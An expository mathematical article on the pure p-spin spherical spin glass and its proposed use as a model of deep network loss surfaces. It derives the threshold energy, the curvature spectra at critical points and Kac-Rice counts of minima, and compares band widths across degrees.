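# The pure p-spin spherical spin glass as a model of neural network loss surfaces, and what its threshold energies predict

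## The model: a random polynomial on a high-dimensional sphere

The pure p-spin spherical spin glass, a model from statistical physics, is a polynomial in N variables with random coefficients and every term of degree p. The variables are the coordinates of a point on a sphere in N dimensions. Physicists worked it out in the 1990s as a simplified, solvable model of glass. About twenty years later, machine-learning researchers took it up because of a puzzle about neural networks.

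Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the weights, to lower a loss function, which measures the network's average error on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, descent would reach the bottom from any starting point. The loss of a network with several layers is not convex, so descent could in principle stop in a local minimum far above the best one, at a height that depends on the starting point. The small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s did train unreliably. But Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that researchers who repeatedly trained larger networks found very similar performance each time. It is not obvious why a non-convex loss would give such uniform results.

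Choromanska and colleagues proposed that, under several simplifying assumptions, the loss of a deep network has the form of a p-spin energy function, with p equal to the number of layers. They also proposed that the low-lying critical points of such a function are concentrated in a band just above the global minimum. They called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) call them very strong in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*.

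### The Hamiltonian and its scaling

A configuration is a list of N real numbers σ = (σ_1, …, σ_N) whose squares add up to N, so it is a point on the sphere of radius √N. The Hamiltonian, the physicists' word for an energy function, assigns to each configuration the number

H(σ) = N^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J_{i1…ip} σ_{i1} ⋯ σ_{ip},

where each of the p indices runs from 1 to N. The N^p coefficients J are the couplings, independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. One draws them once and then holds them fixed, a situation for which physicists use the term quenched disorder. With p = 3 and N = 100 there are already a million couplings, and only the hundred σ's can move.

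The vocabulary comes from magnetism. In the early 1970s experimenters found disordered alloys whose magnetic behaviour fitted no known class, and named them spin glasses. A spin is an atomic magnet that points up or down, and a product of p spins in the energy represents an interaction among those p spins. The spherical model replaces the values ±1 with real numbers under one common constraint, which makes calculus possible. According to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025), Kosterlitz, Thouless and Jones introduced the version with p = 2, and Crisanti and Sommers were the first to analyse the general model properly.

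The prefactor N^(−(p−1)/2) is the only power of N that makes the lowest energies proportional to N. At a fixed σ the energy is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, with variance N^(−(p−1)) (Σ σ_i²)^p = N^(−(p−1)) N^p = N. A typical energy is therefore of order √N, and the energy density u = H/N at a randomly chosen point tends to zero. The lowest energies are much larger in magnitude. A Gaussian variable of variance N falls below −uN with probability of about e^(−Nu²/2), and the sphere contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular configurations, whose energies are nearly independent. Among e^(cN) such configurations the lowest energy lies near −N√(2c). The depth of the landscape therefore grows in proportion to N, as the energy of a physical sample grows with its size. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, call the scaling of the couplings essential for this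 reason.

### Covariance and overlap

How similar are the energies of two configurations σ and τ? Multiply H(σ) by H(τ) and average over the couplings. The product of two different couplings averages to zero and the square of a coupling averages to one, so only the matching terms survive, and the remaining sum factorises:

E[H(σ)H(τ)] = N^(−(p−1)) Σ σ_{i1}τ_{i1} ⋯ σ_{ip}τ_{ip} = N^(−(p−1)) (Σ σ_i τ_i)^p = N q^p.

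Here q = (σ·τ)/N is the overlap of the two configurations. It equals 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) shows by a symmetry argument that two points picked at random on the sphere have an overlap of order 1/√N. For N = 10,000 that is about 0.01, so almost all pairs of configurations are nearly perpendicular. *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape* (2024) notes that the two energies are independent when the overlap is exactly zero.

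The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian random function completely, so a zero mean and the covariance N q^p can define the model in place of the explicit polynomial. Because the covariance depends on σ and τ only through their overlap, rotating the sphere leaves the landscape's statistics unchanged. The degree p controls how quickly the correlation between the energies at two points falls as their overlap decreases. At overlap 0.9, the correlation is 0.73 for p = 3 and 0.35 for p = 10.

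The pure models are also the components of more general models. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) cites a classical theorem of Schoenberg that applies to Gaussian functions on the sphere whose covariance depends on the overlap in the same way in all dimensions. It implies that, apart from a constant shift, every such function is a sum of independent pure terms of different degrees.

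### Mean-field structure, and why one draw stands for all

Every variable in H interacts with every other, so there is no notion of near and far. Physicists call such a model mean-field. Subag contrasts two models proposed in 1975. In the Edwards-Anderson model only neighbouring sites of a grid interact, while in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model any two spins do. The second is less realistic, and whether the two behave alike is still disputed, but mean-field models are easier to solve. After averaging over J, the N variables enter only through overlaps, which reduces a calculation with N unknowns to one with a handful.

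The missing geometry also affects whether the system can escape traps. On a grid, a system stuck in a bad state can escape by growing a droplet of a better one. The energy added grows with the droplet's surface and the energy saved grows with its volume, so the barrier stays finite. A mean-field model has no surfaces, and Castellani and Cavagna point out that its barriers can therefore become infinite as N grows, trapping the system in a bad state permanently.

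Each draw of the couplings gives a different polynomial, but many of the model's predictions do not depend on the draw. Pacco compares this to samples of one material, which contain different impurities but share their bulk properties. Such quantities are called self-averaging, and a short argument shows that the lowest energy density, the minimum of the Hamiltonian H divided by N, is one of them. At a fixed σ, H is linear in the couplings, and the squares of their coefficients sum to N (the variance found above). Moving the whole set of couplings by a distance d therefore changes H by at most d√N at every σ, so its minimum also changes by at most d√N. The Poincaré inequality for independent Gaussians then bounds the variance of the minimum by N, and that of the lowest energy density by 1/N. For N = 10,000, the standard deviation of this density across draws is at most 0.01. Its limit for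 large N is a fixed number called the ground state level.

### Critical points, and two ways to count them

A critical point is a configuration where the gradient along the sphere is zero, so no small step on the sphere changes the energy to first order. This gradient is the ordinary gradient in N dimensions minus its component along σ, so it has N − 1 independent components.

Curvature needs slightly more care. The Hessian along the sphere is the matrix

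∇²H − (σ·∇H/N) I,

taken in the N − 1 directions tangent to the sphere, where I is the identity matrix. The second term is there because a straight step of length s leaves the sphere by about s²/(2√N), and the return to the surface picks up some of the outward slope. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures at the point. The number of negative ones is the index, which counts the independent downhill directions. A minimum has index 0, a maximum has index N − 1, and everything between is a saddle. For the dynamics the distinction matters a good deal: a trajectory can get stuck near a point of index 0, whereas points of higher index let it move on, as *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 3-Spin Spherical Model* (2013) explains.

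The number of critical points, unlike the lowest energy, is not in general self-averaging. Suppose that all but a fraction e^(−N) of the draws of the couplings had e^N minima, and that the rest had e^(3N). The average would be about e^(2N), because the rare draws dominate it, but a typical landscape would have only e^N. Physicists therefore distinguish the annealed calculation, which takes the logarithm of the average count, from the quenched one, which averages the logarithm of the count. The annealed result is easier to obtain and is never smaller than the quenched one. It is also sometimes sufficient. If the average number of critical points of some kind tends to zero, nearly every draw has none, since the probability of at least one cannot exceed the average number.

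### Conventions

All energies below are for minimisation with covariance N q^p, the convention of *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, 2010). Most physicists use N q^p/2 instead. For example, *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi, 2022) puts a minus sign in front of the sum, restricts it to ordered indices i1 < … < ip, and gives the couplings variance p!/(2N^(p−1)). The minus sign changes nothing, because J and −J are equally likely, and the ordering matters only at lower order in N, but the factor 1/2 divides every energy by √2. The threshold level, at which typical critical points turn from saddles into minima, is −2√((p−1)/p) in the present convention. For p = 3 this is −1.633, compared with −1.155 in the physicists' convention.

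Readers moving between the two literatures should check the factor of √2 each time. Auffinger and colleagues mistakenly print 2^(−1/2) instead of √2 in a remark comparing their count of minima with the physicists' formula. Ros uses another normalisation, with covariance Nσ²q^p/p!, where σ² is a noise strength unrelated to the configuration. Setting σ² = p! recovers N q^p.

Some papers maximise H instead of minimising it. Subag, for example, defines the ground state energy as the limit of the largest value of H/N. Because J and −J have the same distribution, this equals the ground state energy defined by minimising, with the opposite sign. Deep minima in one convention correspond to high maxima in the other, and index k becomes N − 1 − k.

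### The case p = 2

For p = 2, linear algebra gives the entire landscape. Only the symmetric part of the couplings contributes, so H(σ) = σ·Mσ, where M = (J + Jᵀ)/(2√N) is a symmetric random matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/(2N). Its eigenvalues are λ_1 < λ_2 < … < λ_N, with unit eigenvectors v_1, …, v_N. At a critical point the gradient 2Mσ must be a multiple of σ, so σ is an eigenvector of M. The critical points are therefore σ = ±√N v_a, exactly 2N of them for every draw, and the energy density at ±√N v_a is λ_a.

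Since σ·∇H = 2H, the correction term in the Hessian is −2λ_a, and the curvatures at ±√N v_a are 2(λ_b − λ_a) for all b other than a. These are negative for the a − 1 eigenvalues below λ_a, so the critical point has index a − 1. For N = 3 this gives six critical points on an ordinary sphere: two minima, two saddles and two maxima. *Quenched dynamics of classical isolated systems* (Cugliandolo, Lozano and colleagues, 2017) finds two minima, two maxima and saddles of every index in between for general N.

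For large N the eigenvalues fill the interval from −√2 to √2 with density (1/π)√(2 − u²), Wigner's semicircle law. The ground state energy density is therefore −√2, about −1.414, which matches the threshold formula at p = 2. The semicircle law also determines the index, the number of directions in which a critical point has downhill curvature. About 9 per cent of the eigenvalues lie below −1, so a critical point at energy density −1 has downhill curvature in about 9 per cent of its directions. This share falls to zero as the energy density approaches −√2, but only the two points ±√N v_1 are minima.

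Both minima of this landscape are global. Folena and colleagues call it convex, which is loose, since a convex function has no saddles. We can show that both minima are global without the Hessian by writing the energy density as a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights (σ·v_a)²/N that sum to one. If any weight is not on λ_1, we can move it there continuously, and the energy decreases throughout.

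Descent is still slow because the two lowest eigenvalues differ by only about N^(−2/3). The weight on each higher eigenvector decays, relative to the weight on v_1, at a rate proportional to the gap between their eigenvalues, so settling into the ground state takes a time that grows as N^(2/3). Along the way, descent steadily slows because the saddles it passes have fewer and fewer downhill directions. Ros describes the problem as easy but slow. Because descent can slow without a local minimum, a training curve that flattens out is weak evidence of one. The landscape is also fragile. *On the dynamics of a spherical spin-glass* shows that adding a random linear term, which physicists call a magnetic field, leaves only two critical points, one minimum and one maximum.

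Local minima above the global minimum first appear at p = 3, and a polynomial without randomness shows why. Let the energy be −(a_1σ_1³ + a_2σ_2³ + a_3σ_3³) on a sphere of radius 1, with a_1 > a_2 > a_3 > 0. The global minimum is at (1, 0, 0), where the energy is −a_1. At (0, 1, 0) the energy is −a_2. A small step ε from there towards (1, 0, 0) raises the energy by about (3/2)a_2ε² through the second term and lowers it by only a_1ε³ through the first. However large a_1 is, the energy rises when ε is small enough, so (0, 1, 0) is a local minimum, and so is (0, 0, 1) by the same argument. With squares in place of cubes, the increase is a_2ε² and the decrease is a_1ε². Since a_1 > a_2, the energy falls, and (0, 1, 0) is no longer a local minimum.

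When p ≥ 3, the equations for a critical point of the random model are no longer linear, and N no longer determines how many solutions they have. The number of critical points grows exponentially with N, as does the number of local minima. Ros calls such a landscape rugged.

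## Why the energy of a critical point fixes its curvature

For p = 2, the eigenvalues of a single matrix gave both the energies and curvatures of the critical points. No such matrix exists for p ≥ 3, but the energy of a critical point still determines nearly all of its curvatures. The Hessian along the sphere is the sum of two parts. One is the same in every direction and proportional to the energy, and the other is a random matrix whose eigenvalues have almost the same distribution everywhere on the sphere. A change in energy therefore shifts the distribution of curvatures up or down with almost no change in its shape.

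### The part proportional to the energy

Every term of H is a product of p coordinates, so multiplying σ by a number t multiplies H by t^p. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree p. Differentiating H(tσ) = t^p H(σ) with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives Euler's identity:

σ·∇H = pH.

The left side measures how fast the energy changes along the ray from the centre of the sphere through σ. Divided by N, it equals pu, and this is the quantity that the sphere constraint subtracts from every curvature. The Hessian along the sphere is therefore

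(∇²H restricted to the tangent directions) − pu I.

At low energy, u is negative, so the second term, which comes from the spherical constraint, raises every curvature by the same amount. With p = 3 and u = −1.5, it adds 4.5 to each of the N − 1 curvatures. The identity holds at every point of the sphere, not only at critical points. Sellke (2023) relies on this in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* to study the points a trajectory passes through as it descends.

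### The random part

To find the distribution of the remaining matrix, take the point σ = (0, …, 0, √N). Rotations leave the statistics of the landscape unchanged, so the result applies to any point chosen without looking at the couplings. Only the last coordinate is nonzero, so only a few couplings contribute. The energy is √N times the coupling J_{N…N}. The slope in direction i is the sum of the p couplings that have one index equal to i and all the others equal to N. The second derivative in two different directions i and j is 1/√N times the sum of the p(p−1) couplings that have one index equal to i, one equal to j and the rest equal to N.

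The couplings are independent and none appears in more than one of these quantities, so fixing the energy and setting the slope to zero does not change the distribution of the second derivatives. Auffinger and colleagues prove this by differentiating the covariance function. In their lemma, the gradient is independent of both the energy and the Hessian, and given the energy, the entries of the Hessian are independent Gaussians, apart from the symmetry of the matrix. After rescaling from their unit sphere to the sphere of radius √N, the diagonal entries have mean −pu and variance 2p(p−1)/N, and the off-diagonal entries have mean zero and variance p(p−1)/N.

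A symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries of this kind, centred on zero, belongs to the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), called "orthogonal" because rotating the axes does not change the probabilities. Physicists had used the same matrix earlier, based on a less formal argument. In *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics*, Kurchan and Laloux observed that each second derivative is a sum of about N^(p−2) terms, and assumed that for large N the couplings in the tangent directions could be treated as uncorrelated with the configuration.

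### The semicircle law

The individual entries of a large GOE matrix are unpredictable, but a histogram of its eigenvalues is almost the same for every draw. If the off-diagonal entries have variance v/N, the eigenvalues fill the interval from −2√v to 2√v with density

(1/(2πv)) √(4v − x²).

The eigenvalues follow the semicircle law, which already appeared for p = 2. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries, roughly N² × v/N = Nv. There are N eigenvalues, so a typical one has size √v, half the semicircle's radius. For the p-spin Hessian, v is p(p−1), so the radius is 2√(p(p−1)).

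The histogram is so stable because the eigenvalues repel one another. Their joint probability density contains a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for every pair, which makes near-coincidences rare. Displacing a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues changes the distances within a number of pairs proportional to N², and has probability of about e^(−cN²) for some constant c. Pulling a single eigenvalue out of the semicircle affects only about N pairs, so its probability is about e^(−cN).

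This difference matters because the couplings determine where the critical points are, so these points might be exceptional. A grid of e^(CN) points, for some constant C, covers the sphere finely. An event that has probability e^(−cN²) at each grid point almost certainly occurs at none of them, whereas one of probability e^(−cN) may occur somewhere. Sellke uses this argument to show that, except with exponentially small probability, every point whose energy density exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin has downhill curvature in a positive fraction of its directions. (Sellke maximises H, so the signs there are reversed.) Single outlying eigenvalues remain possible, and they account for the rare saddles below the threshold.

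### The threshold

Adding the two parts gives a semicircle centred at −pu, so the curvatures of a critical point at energy density u run from

−pu − 2√(p(p−1)) to −pu + 2√(p(p−1)).

The lower end is zero when pu = −2√(p(p−1)), which gives

u = −2√((p−1)/p) = −E_∞.

For p = 3 the radius is 2√6 = 4.899, and the threshold is −4.899/3 = −1.633. At energies above the threshold, part of the semicircle lies below zero, so a critical point is a saddle whose index is proportional to N. At energies below the threshold, the whole semicircle is positive, so a critical point is a minimum unless an eigenvalue outside the semicircle is negative. The threshold falls from −1.414 at p = 2 towards −2 as p grows.

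Auffinger and colleagues show that, for a fixed index k and margin ε > 0, the probability that any critical point of index k has an energy density above −E_∞ + ε is at most about e^(−cN²). A minimum has index 0, so for large N the pure model almost certainly has no exact local minimum, even an atypical one, above −E_∞ + ε.

### Index as a function of energy

The share of downhill directions at a critical point is the area of the shifted semicircle that lies below zero. With t = u/E_∞, and for t between −1 and 1, this share is

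1/2 + (arcsin t + t√(1 − t²))/π.

For p = 3 it gives these values:

| Energy density u | Centre of the semicircle | Range of curvatures | Share of downhill directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.90 to 4.90 | 50% |
| −1 | 3 | −1.90 to 7.90 | 13.6% |
| −1.5 | 4.5 | −0.40 to 9.40 | 1.4% |
| −1.633 | 4.899 | 0 to 9.80 | 0 |

Cavagna, Giardina and Parisi (2001) likewise write, in *Role of saddles in mean-field dynamics above the glass transition*, that fixing the energy of a saddle fixes its typical index. They add that the most numerous saddles have energy zero and index N/2, which is the first row of the table.

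The share of downhill directions falls mostly well above the threshold. It drops by 36 percentage points between u = 0 and u = −1, but by only 1.4 points over the last 0.13 in u before the threshold. Because the semicircle's density vanishes as a square root at its edge, the share close to the threshold grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from it, as Folena and colleagues derive in their lecture notes. Halving that distance cuts the share by a factor of about 2.8. A point slightly above the threshold is formally a saddle, but very few of its directions lead down.

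This curve is the model's first testable prediction for networks. One can check it by finding critical points of the loss at different heights and counting the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at each. The share of negative eigenvalues depends only on the ratio u/E_∞, so the curve has the same shape for every p, and p affects only the position of the threshold.

The predicted curve already appears at small N. Mehta, Stariolo and Kastner, in *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 3-Spin Spherical Model*, found every critical point numerically for sizes between N = 14 and N = 20, with ten draws of the couplings at each size. They averaged the index over all critical points up to a given energy. The average rose with the energy from zero to one half, as predicted, and changed little with N. Near the threshold they fitted a power of about 1.3, where the theory gives 3/2, and their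 fitted thresholds moved towards the predicted value as N increased. Such small systems can hardly settle the exponent. With N = 20 there are 19 curvatures, and the formula predicts fewer than one downhill direction on average once u is below about −1.3, so there are almost no downhill directions to count in the region where the 3/2 power should hold.

The index also rises with energy in systems other than spin glasses. *Saddles on the potential energy landscape of a Lennard-Jones liquid* plots the index against the energy for a simulated liquid whose atoms attract at a distance and repel when close. There too the index extrapolates to zero at a threshold energy above the deepest glassy minima. Above that threshold, the liquid has mostly saddles but also some minima, whereas the pure p-spin model has no minima above its threshold for large N. An increase in the number of downhill directions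 at a network's critical points as the loss rises is therefore only weak evidence for the p-spin form. The shape of the curve and the absence of minima above the threshold are more specific to the p-spin model.

### Marginal minima and the gap below the threshold

A minimum at the threshold is marginal, meaning that its smallest curvatures reach down to zero. A small displacement of length s along a direction of curvature λ raises the energy by λs²/2, so moving along the directions of smallest curvature barely changes the energy. At the threshold for p = 3, only about 17 in 10,000 directions have a curvature below 0.1, while the average curvature is 4.9.

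Marginal minima still confine a system at low temperature. Kurchan and Laloux relate the thermal spread around a minimum to the average of 1/λ over its curvatures λ. This average stays finite at the threshold because the semicircle has so little weight near zero. For p = 3, the average is 0.41 in the convention used here, so at a low temperature T the mean squared displacement per variable is about 0.41T.

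The same fact explains a result that Mehta and his co-authors left open. They looked for an energy at which the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant, raised to the power 1/N, tends to zero, and found none. This quantity is essentially the geometric mean of the curvatures' absolute values. For p = 3, the semicircle law gives it a value of 1.49 at u = 0, rising to 4.04 at the threshold, so it should not vanish at any energy, even in an infinite system.

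Below the threshold a gap opens between zero and the smallest curvature. Kurchan and Laloux give its size, which in the notation used here is

λ_min = p(−E_∞ − u).

The gap grows in proportion to the depth below the threshold. For p = 3, the count of critical points puts the ground state level at about −1.657, only 0.024 below the threshold, so the gap there is 3 × 0.024, or about 0.07. Even the deepest minimum therefore has some directions with about one-seventieth of its average curvature. The gap still affects how a system settles. Near a minimum, as Folena and colleagues explain, a displacement along a direction of curvature λ decays as e^(−λt) under steepest descent. With a gap, every such displacement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ_min t), whereas at a marginal minimum the decay rates extend down to zero for large N.

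Saddles do exist below the threshold. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020) note in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* that these saddles are exponentially rarer than minima and that their number of downhill directions stays finite as N grows. They also note that, at any given energy in the pure model, the index of a critical point differs from the dominant index by at most a finite number. Energy therefore fixes the fraction of directions that are downhill, but it does not always determine whether the index is 0, 1 or 2.

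### Why homogeneity matters

If the terms of H had different degrees, the random matrix would still have its semicircle, but the energy would no longer determine the shift. Suppose H is the sum of a cubic part with energy density u_3 and a quartic part with energy density u_4. The total energy density is u_3 + u_4, but applying Euler's identity to each part gives a shift of −(3u_3 + 4u_4). A point with u_3 = −1 and u_4 = −0.5 has a shift of 5, and a point with the two values exchanged has a shift of 5.5, although both have an energy density of −1.5.

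In such a mixed model, fixing the energy leaves the shift partly random. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) gives the variance of this random part as a constant divided by N, and the constant is zero in the pure case. When the variance is of order 1/N, the probability that the shift differs from its typical value by a fixed amount is exponentially small in N. But a landscape with exponentially many critical points can still contain many with such atypical shifts, so marginal minima can occur over a range of energies instead of at a single level.

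## How many critical points lie at each energy

The shifted semicircle describes the curvatures of a critical point at a given energy, but not how many such points exist, if any. Counting them shows how far the global minimum lies below the threshold, and so how much energy separates it from the end of a descent that stops at the threshold.

### The Kac–Rice formula

In the 1940s Mark Kac and Stephen Rice worked out how to find the average number of zeros of a random function. Take a function g on a line and a short interval of length dx starting at x. The function crosses zero inside the interval if g(x) is within |g′|dx of zero, on the side from which the slope g′ leads towards zero. The probability of this is |g′|dx times φ_x(0), the probability density of g(x) at the value zero. Adding up the intervals gives

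average number of zeros = ∫ E[ |g′(x)| given g(x) = 0 ] φ_x(0) dx.

A critical point is a zero of the gradient, which has N − 1 components, and the derivative of the gradient is the Hessian. The absolute value of the Hessian's determinant therefore takes the place of |g′|. To count only the points with index k and energy density in a set B, one adds an indicator, a factor that is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise:

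E[Crt_k(B)] = ∫ E[ |det Hess(σ)| · 1{H(σ)/N in B, index k} given ∇H(σ) = 0 ] φ_σ(0) dσ.

Here Crt_k(B) is the number of such points, and the integral is over the sphere. The landscape has the same statistics at every σ, so the integral equals the integrand at any one point times the surface area of the sphere. At each point, the gradient is independent of the energy and the Hessian, so we can drop the conditioning on the gradient.

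What remains is a product of four factors, each of which grows or shrinks exponentially with N:

| Factor | Logarithm divided by N, for large N |
|---|---|
| Surface area of the sphere | ½ log(2πe) |
| Density of the gradient at zero | −½ log(2πp) |
| Density of H/N at u | −u²/2 |
| Absolute determinant, for u between −E_∞ and E_∞ | ½ log(p(p−1)) − ½ + pu²/(4(p−1)) |

The last row is the average logarithm of the curvatures' absolute values under the shifted semicircle. The four rows add up to

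½ log(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)).

Energies far from zero are rare, which lowers the count, but their determinants are larger, which raises it. For p = 2 the two effects cancel and the sum is zero at every u, consistent with the landscape having only 2N critical points. For p ≥ 3 the rarity has the larger effect, so the count is largest at u = 0. With p = 3 and u = 0, the four factors per variable are 4.13, 0.230, 1 and 1.49. Their product is √2, so the average number of critical points grows as 2^(N/2).

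### An exact identity

Auffinger and colleagues found a way to evaluate the formula exactly at every N, including the condition on the index. After rescaling, the determinant is the product of the distances |λ_i − x| between the shift x and the N − 1 eigenvalues of a GOE matrix. These distances have the same form as the repulsion factors |λ_i − λ_j| in the joint density of the eigenvalues. The shift x therefore behaves like one more eigenvalue, and x and the others together become the N eigenvalues of a GOE matrix one size larger. At a critical point of index k, exactly k eigenvalues lie below x. The shift is then λ_k, if we number the eigenvalues of the larger matrix upwards from λ_0. The identity is

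E[Crt_k(B)] = 2√(2/p) (p−1)^(N/2) E_GOE[ e^(−N(p−2)λ_k²/(2p)) · 1{λ_k √(2(p−1)/p) in B} ],

where the eigenvalues of the larger matrix fill the interval from −√2 to √2. It replaces a count over a whole landscape with an average over one eigenvalue. For p = 2 the exponential equals 1, and the average number of index-k points in B is twice the probability that λ_k lies in B, in agreement with the two critical points ±√N v_a for each eigenvector.

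The number of critical points in any single draw also has an upper limit. Kim (2026), in *Regularized Bulk Universality versus Bounded-Disorder Nonuniversality*, recalls that a generic polynomial of degree p has at most 2((p−1)^N − 1)/(p−2) critical points, a bound that comes from counting complex solutions. In the smallest interesting case, p = 3 on a circle (N = 2), the bound is 6 and the identity gives an average of 2√7, or about 5.3. For large N, the average is, to leading order, the square root of the maximum.

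### The complexity functions

The complexity of a class of critical points is the growth rate, per variable, of their number. Let Θ_{k,p}(u) be the growth rate of the average number of index-k points with energy density below u. For fixed k, the identity gives

Θ_{k,p}(u) = ½ log(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)) − (k+1) I(u) for u ≤ −E_∞,

Θ_{k,p}(u) = ½ log(p−1) − (p−2)/p for u ≥ −E_∞,

with

I(u) = (2/E_∞²) ∫ √(z² − E_∞²) dz, integrated from u to −E_∞.

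The term ½ log(p−1) comes from the prefactor (p−1)^(N/2), and the quadratic term is the exponential weight rewritten in terms of the energy. The probability of finding one eigenvalue outside the semicircle, at the position that corresponds to u, is about e^(−N I(u)). For λ_k to lie that far out, the k eigenvalues below it must lie at least as far out, so k + 1 eigenvalues each contribute a factor of e^(−N I(u)). Above the threshold the complexity function is constant, because raising u beyond −E_∞ adds no more points of fixed index. The constant (p−2)/p is the value of the quadratic term at the threshold.

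The total number of critical points below u has growth rate Θ_p(u). When u is below the threshold −E_∞, this rate equals Θ_{0,p}(u), because minima outnumber saddles of every index there. Between −E_∞ and 0 it follows the parabola ½ log(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)), and from 0 upwards it stays at ½ log(p−1). Crisanti and Sommers derived the complexity of the minima by a physicists' method in 1995, and their formula agrees with Θ_{0,p}(u) once the normalisations match.

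Choromanska and colleagues reproduce these functions in their paper on networks but misprint the constant above the threshold as (p−2)/(4(p−1)), where it should be (p−2)/p. The misprint makes the function jump at −E_∞, where it should be continuous. At p = 3 and N = 1000, it would raise the predicted number of minima from about e^13 to e^222.

### The band and its layers

Markov's inequality says that the probability of at least one critical point is at most the average number of critical points, so average counts can be used to draw conclusions about single landscapes. Dartois and McKenna (2024), in *Injective norm of real and complex random tensors I*, describe this as a general method for bounding the extreme value of a random function. If the average number of critical points beyond some level is exponentially small, the extreme value almost certainly does not pass that level.

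In the pure p-spin model, Θ_{0,p} is zero at the energy density −E_0. At any fixed distance below −E_0, the probability of finding a critical point is at most about e^(−cN), where c depends on the distance. For example, with p = 3 and N = 1000, the average number of critical points below −1.70 is about e^(−30).

Above the threshold, the corresponding bound for critical points of fixed index is the much stronger e^(−cN²) given earlier. With c = 0.01 and N = 1000, e^(−cN) is e^(−10) and e^(−cN²) is e^(−10,000). The factor (p−1)^(N/2), about e^347 for p = 3, could outweigh e^(−10) but not e^(−10,000). The rate N² is special to the pure model. For mixed models, Auffinger and Ben Arous obtain only the rate N at the upper end in *Complexity of Random Smooth Functions on the High-Dimensional Sphere* (2013).

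With overwhelming probability, all minima and all saddles of fixed index therefore lie between −E_0 and −E_∞. Let −E_k be the energy density at which Θ_{k,p} is zero. Critical points of index k or more are exponentially unlikely below −E_k, so only minima lie between −E_0 and −E_1, only minima and saddles of index 1 lie between −E_1 and −E_2, and so on. The levels −E_k approach the threshold −E_∞ as k grows. *Optimization of random high-dimensional functions* (2022) points out that the complexities of all fixed indices coincide at this threshold.

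The lowest layer also gives a minimum height for the energy barriers, which can grow without limit in a mean-field model. A path from the global minimum to another minimum has to cross a saddle, and every saddle lies at −NE_1 or higher. The path therefore climbs at least N(E_0 − E_1).

### The case p = 3, N = 1000

Choromanska and colleagues plot the average counts for three layers and 1000 variables. For three layers, solving Θ_{0,3}(−E_0) = 0 numerically gives E_0 ≈ 1.657, and the same calculation for higher indices gives E_1 ≈ 1.653 and E_2 ≈ 1.650.

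| Energy density u | Θ_3(u) | Average number of critical points below u, to leading order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3466 | e^347 |
| −1 | 0.2216 | e^222 |
| −1.5 | 0.0653 | e^65 |
| −1.633 (threshold) | 0.0132 | e^13 |
| −1.64 | 0.0098 | e^10 |
| −1.65 | 0.0043 | e^4 |
| −1.657 (ground state) | 0 | 1 |

Because of the parabola, the energy densities of the critical points are roughly Gaussian around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.063, compared with 0.032 for random points on the sphere. A typical critical point is therefore barely lower in energy than a random point.

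To leading order, only e^13 of the e^347 critical points are minima, or one in e^333. For general p this ratio is e^(−N(p−2)/p), so minima make up a smaller share as p increases. Most minima lie near the top of the band, with only about e^10 below −1.64 and e^4 below −1.65. A minimum chosen uniformly at random would therefore almost certainly lie close to the threshold. Descent need not choose uniformly, however, and which minima it reaches depends on the dynamics.

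These figures include only the part of the exponent that is proportional to N. Auffinger and colleagues also compute the next factor for the total, which is about 100 at N = 1000 and raises e^347 to e^351. The correction matters much more for minima, because at finite N the average includes some that lie slightly above the threshold. These minima get closer to the threshold as N grows, but they add a term of order √N to the exponent. A rough calculation from the identity puts this term and smaller corrections at about 11 in total for N = 1000. The average number of minima would then be nearer e^24 than e^13, and most of them would lie about 0.04 above the threshold, which is more than the width of the band.

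The layers are also thin at N = 1000. The lowest one, from −E_0 to −E_1, spans about 4 units of total energy, when the global minimum is near −1657. Minima do not greatly outnumber saddles inside the band either. At an energy of −1.64 per variable, the formulas give e^9.8 minima and e^9.3 saddles of index 1, a ratio of less than 2. The dominance of minima grows exponentially with N, as Choromanska and colleagues write, but for p = 3 the exponent is so small that the effect is slight at N = 1000.

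### How the band widens with the degree

Descent from a random point starts at an energy density close to zero, so the ratio E_∞/E_0 is the share of the greatest possible descent that has already taken place at the threshold. Solving for E_0 at several degrees gives:

| p | E_∞ | E_0 | E_∞/E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 1.789 | 1.888 | 94.7% |
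| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 88.9% |
| 20 | 1.949 | 2.341 | 83.3% |
| 50 | 1.980 | 2.574 | 76.9% |
| 100 | 1.990 | 2.731 | 72.9% |

As p grows, the threshold stays above −2 while the ground state energy keeps falling. Dartois and McKenna show that E_0 divided by √(log p) tends to 1, so the ratio in the last column tends to zero, but it reaches one half only when p is about 200,000.

The claim that all minima are nearly as good as the best one therefore holds in the model at p = 3, but much less well at p = 50. Under the proposed mapping, p is the number of layers, so the model supports the claim most strongly for shallow networks. At 50 layers, a typical minimum of the model misses almost a quarter of the possible descent.

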